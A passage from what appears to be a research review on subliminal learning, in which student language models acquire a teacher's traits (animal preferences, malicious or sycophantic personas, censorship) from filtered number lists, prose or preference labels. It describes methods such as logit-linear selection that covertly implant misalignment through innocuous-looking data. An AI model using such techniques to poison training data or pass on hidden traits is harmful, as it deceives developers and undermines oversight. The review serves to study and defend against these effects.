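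Zhang and Chen stress that the theorem covers only the first training step. Ordinary fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and $J$ changes as the weights move. In their experiments with small image classifiers, students learned more as the teacher's displacement grew, up to a point, and then learned less.

Finally, a system prompt does not change any weights. For a prompted teacher, $\Delta$ has to stand for a weight change that would imitate the prompt's effect, and the theorem does not show that a small one exists. Most of the animal-preference experiments used prompted teachers, so they need further explanation.

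### What the training inputs reveal

The factor $J\Delta$ implies that a student can learn only from the parts of the teacher's change that affect its outputs on the training inputs. Zhang and Chen tested this with networks that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They retrained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while keeping its digit labels correct, then trained the student to copy the teacher's outputs for digits only. Small convolutional students picked up almost none of the confusion. A narrow, fully connected student confused the two garments at 41% of its teacher's rate, and a simulated quantum network did so at 95%. The digits were the same each time, so the amount transferred depended on how separately each kind of network handled the two tasks.

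*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to language models. The teacher had a steering vector $\Delta$ that made it favor an animal. The student could train only a vector of its own in the same layers, which made the two vectors directly comparable. For a model that outputs probabilities, $J^\top J$ is replaced by the Fisher matrix $F$, which measures how strongly each direction of change affects the next-token probabilities. The student's first step therefore points along $F\Delta$, which amplifies the parts of $\Delta$ that most affect the numbers the model writes and may look little like $\Delta$ itself.

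Further steps correct this gradually. If a direction has strength $\lambda$ in $F$, then after $k$ steps the student has recovered a fraction

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the teacher's component along it. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, 20 steps recover 88%. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, they recover 2%. When a Qwen student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for just 500 lists, it had recovered 99% in the strongest group of directions after 10,000 steps and 77% in the weakest.

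Students that saw only sampled tokens did much worse, even with tens of thousands of lists. A sampled token is a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities. With $N$ tokens, the random error in the gradient along a direction of strength $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$. Recovering the direction fully means dividing by $\lambda$, which turns the error into $1/\sqrt{\lambda N}$, so the weakest directions become the noisiest. More passes over the same lists cannot average this error away, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that repeated lists are a poor substitute for new ones. But fresh completions of the same prompts worked as well as new prompts.

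Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts far more numbers than a single vector contains, so the figure of a few hundred lists does not apply to it. The analysis still helps explain why a null result from a small dataset is weak evidence about a larger one, since sampling noise can hide a difference that more data would reveal.

### Entangled and divergence tokens

Several researchers have looked for the tokens that carry a trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) attributes to Zur and colleagues the early idea that some tokens are entangled. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand internal dimensions to represent them, so some tokens must overlap. If "owl" and "087" overlap, making either more probable also makes the other slightly more probable. An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" a little too often, and a student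 that learned to do the same would come to favor owls.

A model can link a number to an animal. When a prompt told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, its probability of naming the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This shows that a number in the prompt can change a model's answer, but not whether the same link transmits a trait when a student model trains on thousands of number lists.

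Later tests count against the idea that entangled tokens explain the transfer. Rearranging the numbers in a dataset removes most of the transfer, even though each number's frequency stays the same. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that transfer needs neither entangled tokens nor logit leakage, in which a large sample of tokens gradually reveals the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that always writes its most probable token reveals far less about the alternatives, yet Nief and colleagues found that such a teacher produced the strongest transfer of a preference for cats. For eagles, more random sampling worked better.

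*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* proposes instead that divergence tokens carry the trait. The researchers compared the next tokens that teachers with different favorite animals would write, given the same text. At about 5% to 18% of positions, the teachers would not all write the same token, and the tokens at those positions are the divergence tokens. A student trained only on divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while a student trained on all the other tokens acquired little or none of it. The training data came from one teacher, and the researchers used the others only to locate the divergence tokens.

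The one-step result makes this plausible, because where the trait does not change the teacher's probabilities, the corresponding entry of $J\Delta$ is zero and the token adds only noise. Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why learning a particular digit should make a model fond of cats.

### The likelihood score and drift

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured the signal more finely. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they defined the preference gap

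$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait prompt}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}_k, p).$$

Dividing $G$ by the number of tokens in the response gives a likelihood score, which measures how much more probable the trait prompt makes the response, per token.

A response's gap is its log-probability with the trait prompt minus its log-probability without it. The gap can be negative for a single response, but its average over a biased teacher's own responses cannot be. That average equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distributions with and without the trait prompt, which is positive whenever the prompt changes what the teacher writes. Suppose a teacher begins 60% of its lists with an odd number when given the trait prompt and 50% without it. The gap is $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182$ for an odd start and $\ln(0.4/0.5) = -0.223$ for an even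 one, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.4 \times 0.223 \approx 0.02$. That is too small to notice in one list, but it adds up to about 200 over 10,000 lists.

The five most affected tokens in a list accounted for an average of 71% of the total absolute gap when the teacher was malicious and 67% when it was owl-loving. Lists in a comparable dataset averaged 39 tokens, so five tokens are about 13% of a list, which is within the range for divergence tokens.

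According to Liu and colleagues, these small signals accumulate during training and cause the student to drift along a direction associated with the trait. A single example's gap correlated only weakly with the drift it caused in one step (between 0.05 and 0.27). But when the researchers sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated much more strongly with its student's drift (between 0.77 and 0.85).

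In another experiment that bears directly on matching, they sorted lists from one cat-loving Qwen teacher into six sets of 10,000 by how much more probable an owl prompt made them than prompts about other animals did. Students trained on the top two sets mentioned owls in about 16% of their answers, and students trained on the other four did so in less than 1%. All six sets had the same provenance up to the sorting, and the teacher had never been given an owl prompt. For Llama, only the top set had a clear effect, at 9%. Each result comes from a single run.

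The researchers also added a penalty to training that held the drift near zero. The Qwen students' rate of owl answers fell from 31% to 2%, and their rate of malicious responses fell from about 30% to 6%. This is limited support for the mechanism, because the researchers measured drift by the student's probabilities for trait-related answers on a fixed set of questions. Holding those probabilities down would suppress the trait however the student had acquired it.

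### Steering vectors

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes an explanation for how training on numbers can pass on a preference for an animal. A prompt such as "You love cats." shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly the same direction whatever the user asks. This shift recognizably changes answers about animals, and it also slightly changes other output, including numbers, in ways that depend on the particular model. Filtering removes every mention of cats but leaves these slight changes. A student with the same internals can reproduce them most easily by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also gives it the preference for cats.

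To test this, the researchers computed the average difference between the model's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. They then intervened at both ends of the pipeline:

- When they left the trait prompt in place but removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote, its students acquired almost none of the preference.
- When they took the prompt away and added the direction instead, students did acquire the preference.
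- Fine-tuning moved students' activations in a direction close to the teacher's. Adding the students' direction to the untrained model produced the preference without any fine-tuning.
- Resetting the student's activations along its learned direction to the untrained model's values removed more than half of the preference.

The last result leaves a substantial part of the effect unexplained, and the researchers do not claim that one vector accounts for all of it. They found broadly similar results with code, paraphrases and a fine-tuned teacher.

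The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly each prompt's vector could make the untrained Qwen model name the animal, and how strongly a student trained for that animal acquired the preference. The two measures had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and none of those preferences transferred. The vector for peacocks worked well, and the student had acquired that preference after ten passes over the data, though not after two.

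Students also learned random steering vectors, which have no recognizable meaning. The students' activations moved toward the steered teacher's, and the students became better at predicting its text, but no trait appeared. A student can therefore absorb a change that behavioral tests don't detect.

If the side effects depend on the model, transfer between models should be weak. Steering Qwen with its own cat vector made it better at predicting numbers from a cat-loving Qwen. In the corresponding test between models, steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

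### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B students on 30,000 lists from either prompted or steered teachers. In students of steered teachers, the change in activations closely matched the steering vector. The match was strongest at the layer where the researchers had added the vector, and the tokens the change promoted most were words such as "Cats" and "CAT". Students of prompted teachers had no such peak at any layer, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly.

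The two papers looked for different vectors. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* compared students with the shift that the trait prompt causes. Hadley and Gultepe compared them with a vector made from requests such as "Tell me about cats", minus the average for 55 animals. The concept of a cat and an instruction to love cats may well have different directions, so a student could have learned the instruction's direction without resembling the concept's.

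Their other test does not have this weakness. They froze the student's weights and trained only a vector, added at one layer, on the same lists. The vector produced an even stronger preference than LoRA did when trained on lists from steered teachers, but no reliable preference when trained on lists from prompted teachers. So in these two models, a single vector at one layer could not carry what the student learned from a prompted teacher.

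The two papers' results could be reconciled if the student learns a direction but applies it only in certain contexts. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the students' preference depended on the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. When the researchers copied the early layers' outputs from such a student into an untrained model with a different prompt, the preference appeared. This worked at many different positions, though not at the last one before the answer. A vector added everywhere only crudely imitates an effect that a particular word switches on. Running both papers' tests on the same students would settle the matter directly, but nobody has yet done so.

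Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the signal depends on meaningless structure in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link between cats and numbers came from something the model had learned, such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The researchers caution that they ran only one version of this test. Noise might also make a model easier to influence in general. Training noisy students on text that visibly shows a trait would help rule that out.

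### The dispute over shared initialization

If the signal lies in accidental structure, a student should need to share that structure with its teacher. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that shared initialization is required, but Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues argue in *Learning Through Noise* (2026) that closely matched starting weights are unnecessary.

One experiment, building on a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues, used small networks for recognizing handwritten digits. Each network had hidden layers followed by two output layers, or heads. One head classified digits, and the other produced auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher network learned to classify digits. A student network then saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. When the two started from the same weights, the student could afterwards classify digits despite never training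 on them.

Brockers and colleagues then replaced parts of the student's starting weights with new random values:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Student's digit recognition |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers | less efficient, but well above chance with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | strongly reduced |
| Classification head | no better than chance |

Students with one layer more or fewer than the teacher also learned, as did convolutional students, so a shared start was not necessary. It was also not sufficient, because transfer collapsed even between networks that started out identical when the researchers made the last hidden layer very wide. This happened mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifted during training.

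This is consistent with the theorem, which gives one condition under which the first step must help but does not rule out others. If the heads of both networks translate internal states into outputs in the same way, matching the outputs pushes the student's internal states toward the teacher's, even when the student's hidden layers started from different values.

It is still unknown whether this holds for language models. The equivalent of both heads would be the final layer, which turns internal states into token probabilities, and models from one family often have similar final layers. The digit students also had an easier task because they saw the teacher's exact numerical outputs on 60,000 noise images per pass, while a student trained on sampled text sees one token at a time.

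Results from language models mostly show weak transfer between families. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers write 40,000 lists each, then kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood scores under each student model. When the student was the same model as its owl-loving teacher, it mentioned owls in 7% to 29% of its answers after training. When the two were different models, the rate was at most about 2%, close to the rate before training. Five of the six cross-model sets had higher average scores than the same-model sets, so a high score at the start of training does not guarantee transfer to another model.

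The requirement seems looser within a model family. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, vectors from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think each helped to predict the other model's trait-prompted text, including numbers. This result and the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o suggest that using a different model is a safe control only when the two models have separate origins. Even then, some caution is needed, because Feng and colleagues found faint transfer from Qwen to Llama with a million lists.

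### Which pairs of datasets should differ

The explanations overlap, but they disagree about when two training sets will have different effects on the same student.

| Account | Sets that should differ in effect | Sets that should not |
|---|---|---|
| One-step result | sets whose teachers give different outputs on the training inputs | sets whose teachers give the same outputs on the same inputs |
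| Entangled tokens | sets with different frequencies of trait-linked tokens | a set and a shuffled copy of it |
| Divergence tokens | sets that differ where the trait changes the teacher's next token | sets that differ only at other positions |
| Steering vectors | sets from a prompted and an unprompted teacher, if the prompt's vector can steer the student | the same two sets, if the vector cannot steer the student |
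| Trait-direction drift | sets with different average likelihood scores, even from one teacher | sets with equal average scores under the student |

The shuffling experiment contradicts the entangled-token prediction, so equal word counts are poor evidence that two sets match. Training on selected tokens directly supports the divergence-token prediction, which implies that two sets can agree at more than 80% of positions and in nearly every summary statistic and still teach different preferences. The six sorted sets support the drift prediction, but only within one model, and even there the order was imperfect. Qwen students trained on the set ranked second-highest for malicious responses misbehaved more often than those trained on the highest.

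In the worked persona-training example, a hidden signal would affect the comparison with the unprompted control but largely cancel out in the comparison with the deletion control. If the steering-vector account is right, researchers could estimate beforehand how much the signal matters by checking whether the persona prompt's vector changes the base model's behavior. But the traits in these experiments were mostly animals, styles of speech and a malicious persona, and a constitution with many separate statements may not reduce to one vector.

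In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, a prompted teacher and a steered teacher with the same favorite animal wrote lists that changed students internally in different ways. If a researcher prompts the teacher in one arm of a study and steers or fine-tunes it in the other, the training sets may therefore have different effects, even when both teachers have the same persona and every visible answer agrees.

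## Experiments with ordinary text and preference data

Persona studies train on conversations, documents and preference pairs rather than lists of numbers. In prose, a teacher's trait can appear both in what the teacher chooses to say and in patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The number experiments nearly eliminate the first, so they can't show how much each contributes when both are present. Experiments with ordinary text suggest that both contribute, and that prose influences unrelated models more readily than numbers do.

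### Two scores for a response

Researchers can score a response by how much more probable a trait prompt makes it, or by how strongly the model represents the trait when reading it. The likelihood score, which Liu and colleagues used on number lists, takes the first approach. In its simplest form, it compares a trait prompt $s$ with no system prompt at all. For a response $r$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $p$, it is

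$$\ell(p, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(r_t \mid s, p, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})\Big],$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $r_t$.

Suppose the trait prompt is "You love owls." and the response is "Walk home at dusk", with one token per word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability without the trait prompt | Probability with it | Difference in logs |
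|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| home | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.051 |
| dusk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.405 |

The differences add up to 0.449, so the trait prompt makes the whole response $e^{0.449} \approx 1.57$ times as probable. Dividing by four gives a likelihood score of 0.112, or an average increase of about 12% per token. Without the division, long responses could get extreme scores just because they have more tokens.

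The likelihood score does not measure whether a clue is meaningful. Most of this score comes from "dusk", which a reader might connect with owls, but a number that became 1.5 times as probable for no recognizable reason would have contributed exactly as much.

The persona projection uses the model's internal activations instead. Researchers first collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, and average the activations in each group. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, $v$. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of a response, the projection is

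$$\pi(p, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{h_t \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

In two dimensions, for example, projecting an average activation of $(2, 1)$ onto the vector $v = (3, 4)$ gives $(6 + 4)/5 = 2$. The persona vector is a kind of steering vector, used here to measure activations instead of changing them.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can screen training data by how far each example's activations diverge from the base model's along a persona vector. This can flag examples that content filters based on language models miss, but it can detect a trait only if the text makes the model represent that trait.

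### Prose compared with numbers

In *Covert Influence Between Language Models* (2026), Shah and colleagues compared the two scores across 19 animal traits. They also tested whether training on high-scoring examples makes a trait transfer more strongly to a different model.

| Test | Prose | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Persona projection predicts transfer | yes | no |
| Likelihood score predicts transfer within one model | yes | yes |
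| High likelihood scores strengthen transfer to another model | yes | no |

The pattern makes sense if prose carries clues that different models interpret the same way, while numbers carry mainly model-specific signals. A model is unlikely to represent an owl when it reads a list of numbers, so the projection has nothing to detect. The trait prompt still changes the probabilities of the numbers, and the likelihood score measures that change. But another model links different numbers to owls, if any, so examples that score high under the first model have no special effect on it.

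This agrees with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, which holds that one vector has both recognizable and model-specific effects on what a model writes. One of the paper's results fits this account less well. Steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers but did not change how well it predicted Qwen's prose. The researchers tested four animals and six emotions and did not filter the prose, so even openly expressed traits did not help OLMo predict it. A simple vector may be too crude to capture how a trait affects prose.

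The comparison by Shah and colleagues is also limited to animal preferences. A fondness for owls has a few obvious associations, such as night, forests and wisdom. A persona like "honest and careful" affects the choice of arguments and the tone of nearly every answer, so its visible effects on the text are probably larger and harder to list.

### Ordinary answers and paraphrases

Some traits pass through ordinary prose that has no obvious connection to them. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in text, then had it answer instructions from Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday requests. They trained one student, a copy of the original model, on those answers, and a second copy on the original model's own answers to the same instructions. The second student counted letters correctly 26.6% of the time, the same as before training, while the first did better.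 The effect was stronger when the researchers restricted both the teacher's and the student's training to the attention weights, the part of the network that moves information between tokens.

By most standards, the two sets of answers match in content. The prompts and purpose are the same, and both sets come from versions of one model. Skill at counting letters has no obvious effect on advice about budgeting or health. A student from another model family gained nothing from the teacher's answers, although it could learn to count letters when trained directly. This result is among the best evidence that ordinary prose can carry a model-specific signal.

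Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and about 11,000 of the teacher's answers. LoRA students improved by roughly the same amount at every rank from 1 to 128, and fully fine-tuned students improved about half as much. But in an earlier experiment, full fine-tuning on 25,800 number lists had passed on almost none of a teacher's preference for cats. The traits and teachers also differed between these experiments, so the type of text may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, results from small sets of number lists are not enough to assume that full fine-tuning blocks hidden transfer from prose.

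Paraphrasing gives the teacher less freedom than answering questions, since the original sentence fixes what the teacher has to say. But Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrases by an animal-loving teacher still passed on preferences for dolphins and eagles. The signal must lie in the choice of words and word order, unless the judge that compared meanings missed a difference. Steering vectors gave similar results for paraphrases and numbers, which suggests a common mechanism. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model, so their results cannot show whether the paraphrases contained faint meaningful clues or a signal peculiar to that model.

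### Choosing among existing preference pairs

A student model can also pick up a trait from text that no biased model wrote. In preference data, each prompt $p$ has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. Developers often train on this data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

The selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* is called logit-linear selection. A selector model scores each example with and without a system prompt $s$ that describes some behavior:

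$$w = \big[\log P(r^+ \mid s, p) - \log P(r^- \mid s, p)\big] - \big[\log P(r^+ \mid p) - \log P(r^- \mid p)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favors the preferred response with the system prompt, and the second measures the same thing without it. The score is the first minus the second. Suppose the log-probabilities of the two responses are −40.0 and −42.0 with an owl prompt, and −41.0 and −42.5 without it. The model favors the first response by 2.0 with the prompt and by 1.5 without it, so the score is 0.5. Being the better response doesn't raise the score by itself, because quality raises both brackets equally.

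*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes a test on Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. The researchers scored the examples with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, kept the top tenth, and removed any directly related to the target behavior. They then trained a student on the remaining examples without the system prompt. To test animal preferences, they removed every example that mentioned the animal, then counted how often the trained model mentioned it in 1,000 answers to general questions. One trained model, asked about personal finances, compared unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes.

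In the foreign-language experiment mentioned earlier, the system prompt told the selector to answer only in the foreign language, and the researchers restricted the training data to English. In the persona experiment, the prompt described an evil ruler, and students trained on the examples the selector favored gave misaligned answers.

In a later experiment in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the small model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct scored 740,000 Tulu pairs, with each response cut to 20 tokens. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and another 25,000 for misalignment. They then trained five models on each selection, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. Every trained model showed more of the target trait than it had before training, and more than the same model trained on a random subset of the pairs.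 The random subset controlled for the possibility that preference training made the models more sycophantic whichever pairs were selected.

### Why many weak examples add up

The proposed explanation begins with a simplified description of a language model. It treats the log-probability of a response as approximately the product of two vectors,

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle,$$

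where $\phi(s)$ depends only on the system prompt and $\psi(p, r)$ only on the prompt and response. Writing $\varnothing$ for an empty system prompt, the selection score becomes

$$w \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(p, r^+) - \psi(p, r^-) \rangle.$$

The first vector is the direction in which the system prompt moves the model, and the second is the direction in which the training example moves it. A positive score means the two directions agree at least slightly. According to the lecture notes for *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, about 10,000 dimensions capture much of the structure in real models' log-probabilities.

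A simplified calculation shows how much selecting examples can affect training in a space of that size. If each example's direction is random and has length 1, its component along the system prompt's direction will typically be about 0.01, positive or negative, which is far too small to notice. For 25,000 randomly chosen examples, these components mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 1.6 in either direction. If a researcher keeps only examples with positive components, the average is about 0.008, and 25,000 of them add up to 200. All the other components combined have a total length of about 158. The largest effect of training would therefore be to move the student toward the behavior in the system prompt, even though each example contributes very little.

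Real examples do not point in random directions, and the formula is only an approximation. A theorem in the same work shows that, if the approximation holds, training on the selected examples shifts the student's preferences among them in a way that correlates with the shift the system prompt would cause. Experiments are needed to determine whether the student then says "elephant" in an answer about budgeting.

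The description may also explain why the selected sets affect unrelated models. If different models have similar vectors $\psi$ for the same text, an example that pushes one model toward a behavior will push the others that way too. This similarity is a working assumption in the notes. The five-student experiment gives it some support, but number lists fail to transfer, which would be hard to explain unless the similarity is much weaker for numbers than for prose.

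Selection does not always work. When Feng and colleagues used it to pass on a preference for owls, students trained on one dataset barely acquired the preference if the DPO setting that keeps a student close to its starting model was weak. Making that setting eight times as strong increased the transfer, much as weight penalties did with numbers.

### Two sets from one pool

Logit-linear selection shows that two training sets can come from the same pool without being equivalent, so a shared pool is not enough to establish that they match. Suppose researchers have 100,000 responses from one teacher and take 25,000 for each arm. If they choose at random, the average likelihood scores will differ only by chance. If they choose by any rule that correlates with the score, one arm will push the student toward the trait more than the other does. In a small version of this, Liu and colleagues sorted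 responses from a single cat-loving teacher into sets, some of which produced a preference for owls while others did not.

Such a rule can enter a persona study in many ways, none of which adds text to the data. A judge model may keep only the answers that seem in character. A filter may remove answers in which the assistant names itself, and these may also be the warmest or most reflective ones. Researchers may keep only the best answers from one arm but use the other arm's answers unfiltered.

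The effect of ordinary filtering is less certain because the experiments above deliberately selected examples and kept only a small fraction of them. A filter that removes 5% of the responses for unrelated reasons should usually shift the average score much less. Researchers can avoid the problem by applying the same filter to both arms and randomly trimming the larger set, or estimate its size by comparing the arms' scores.

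Some preference data favor the trait before any selection. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues had a model answer each question with and without an owl prompt, and used the prompted answer as the preferred response and the unprompted one as the rejected response. Training on the high-scoring pairs led to stronger transfer than training on a random set of the same size. *Open Character Training* builds its preference data similarly, with answers written under a constitution as the preferred responses. Filtering such pairs can therefore change how strongly a model learns the persona, even if every remaining pair looks like a fair example of it.

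### Signals in preference labels

Two preference datasets can contain exactly the same text and still differ in which response is labeled "preferred". In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels alone can transmit a trait. An unprompted Qwen2.5-7B model wrote five continuations of each of many number lists, and a second copy acted as the judge. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much its probability under the judge increased when the judge was prompted to love a certain animal. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

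They then trained one student on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They asked the students multiple-choice questions about favorite animals and compared the probabilities the students gave to the judge's animal. The table shows how often the first student in each comparison gave that animal the higher probability after DPO, so 50% would mean no consistent difference.

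| Comparison | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal labels against swapped labels | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Normal labels against control | 80% | 96% | 44% |
| Swapped labels against control | 2% | 4% | 28% |

The comparison between normal and swapped labels is the most informative. Both students were trained on the same prompts and the same numbers, so any check of the text would have found a perfect match, yet the labels made a clear difference for cats and lions. The control is weaker evidence because its preferred responses were the ones to which an unprompted judge assigned the highest probability, rather than ones picked at random. This trained the control student to favor typical number lists.

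The judge picked a best and a worst from five continuations for each example. There are 20 ways to do this, which is about 4.3 bits. The researchers describe the labels as carrying a single bit per example, which counts only the order within a pair. Even 4.3 bits is very little compared with the text of a response.

The effect was inconsistent in other ways. A second round of labeling and training widened the gap between normal and swapped students for all three animals when the students trained only on the chosen responses, but narrowed it for all three under DPO. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more realistic judge, which compared two responses and chose the one that better matched its preferences. When this judge had only a prompt to love cats, the labels clearly affected the students, but in the direction opposite to the judge's preference: the student with normal labels favored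 cats less than the student with swapped labels did on every question.

Most persona studies that use a judge ask it to compare responses in this way, so the results from exact probabilities probably overstate the risk. But changing the judge's instructions between arms changes the training signal, even if the responses are identical.

### Is the signal in filtered prose readable?

Researchers disagree about what remains after they filter a trait out of prose. It could be a model-specific signal like the one in number lists, or faint clues in wording, tone or choice of examples that a careful reader could in principle find. How to match two arms depends on which it is, because better reading could reveal the clues but not a model-specific signal. Using a teacher from another model family would avoid most of that signal, but the clues would remain.

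According to Feng and colleagues, filtered text has still shifted the preferences of student models from other model families. They add that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in such text, which people and language models could often identify by reading. The transfer across families favors readable traces as the explanation, since a signal specific to one model should have little effect on another.

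Feng and colleagues looked for traces of Catholicism in a published set of answers from a teacher model that favored it. A judge model had already removed every answer it identified as related to the religion. About one in 200 of the remaining answers contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A different judge model, given the same instructions, rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained these words, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers then generated new answers with the same teacher and filtered them with the second judge. Students trained on this set named Catholicism about half as often as before.

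The drop suggests that the first judge had missed clues that mattered. However, it comes from one run in which both the judge and the answers were new. Half of the effect also remains unexplained, and could come from even fainter clues or from something no reader would find.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) studied traits that a teacher shows without being prompted to. The teacher, Gemma-3-27B, tends to express distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. It answered 20,000 ordinary prompts, and Conmy removed every exchange in which a judge found any negative emotion, then trained a Qwen base model on the rest. The student still expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama teacher's answers. Combining several passes of the judge removed about twice as many answers as a single pass, but only lowered the student's average distress score from 0.68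 to 0.63 out of 10.

This is weaker evidence against readable traces than it first appears, because the passes used similar judges, which may all have missed the same clues, and checked only for negative emotion. The clues could reflect a related trait, such as apologizing too readily. Conmy leaves the cause open and notes that filters can miss indirect associations, such as the one between London and rain.

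A test with political censorship raises the same difficulty. Conmy trained a Llama student on ordinary answers from a Qwen model that often denies well-documented facts about China. A classifier flagged four of the 20,000 answers as sensitive. With those four removed from the training data, the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible. If so, a reader could find the responsible examples, but would first have to work out that general political answers matter.

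Evidence for a model-specific signal comes mainly from the letter-counting experiment, where ordinary answers contain no plausible clues to the trait and the trait did not transfer to another model family. Some traits may therefore spread through clues in the content and others through a model-specific signal. Attitudes and moods affect what a model says about many subjects, so they leave clues that other models can learn from. A narrow skill may change only small statistical details of the model's prose.

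A third possible explanation is that the signal means nothing to a reader but works on many models. Logit-linear selection relies on similarities between models that would allow this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, among base models without chat training, subliminal learning did not require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. It also reports that transfer between two models could be stronger in one direction than in the other. If unreadable signals can cross between models, transfer to another model family does not prove that the text contained a readable clue.

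Researchers could test these explanations by training two students, one related to the teacher and one not, on the same text under increasingly strict filters. If readable traces carry the trait, it should weaken in both students as the filters get stricter. If a model-specific signal carries it, the trait would stay about as strong in the related student. If many models share the signal, the trait would stay as strong in both.

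Persona studies don't usually remove the persona's influence from the teacher's answers, so their comparison with an unprompted control has a simpler problem. The visible differences in reasons and tone may well affect the student more than anything that survives a filter.

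## Narrow training data that change behavior broadly

Two training sets can also fail to match because of a difference that readers can see but wrongly judge too small or too remote to matter. This can happen without any hidden signal, because training on narrow data can change a model's behavior broadly.

### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges in which the user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. The names, which include "Arctic Yager" and "Black-capped Titmouse", come from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

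After three passes over these examples, the model answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were in the nineteenth century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Other test questions covered which diseases to worry about most, how nations should manage immigration, and which inventions would most change everyday life.

The model's answer of 38 states was correct for 1876 to 1889, but the United States had only 26 when Audubon's book came out, so the model had not simply picked up the date of the source. Betley, Cocola and colleagues use "persona" loosely, for a set of behaviors that may have only the century in common.

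For comparison, the researchers used one list of 171 names from Audubon's book that are still in use and another of 208 current names that a language model generated. Both lists have the same subject and form of answer as the main set, so they separate the effect of the names' age from the effect of training a model to name birds. Someone checking whether the old and modern sets match would find bird names in both. A careful reader might notice that some names are out of date, but would be unlikely to predict that training on them would lead a model to answer 38 states.

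The effect is much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b on 5,000 examples with either all archaic or all current names. Both models gave nineteenth-century answers at most 4.9% of the time, whichever names they were trained on.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the GPT-4.1 result in terms of probability. Let $D$ be the training data, $H_{19}$ the hypothesis that the assistant has a nineteenth-century persona, and $H_{\text{now}}$ the hypothesis that it is an ordinary modern assistant. Bayes' rule gives

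$$\frac{P(H_{19}\mid D)}{P(H_{\text{now}}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid H_{19})}{P(D\mid H_{\text{now}})} \times \frac{P(H_{19})}{P(H_{\text{now}})}.$$

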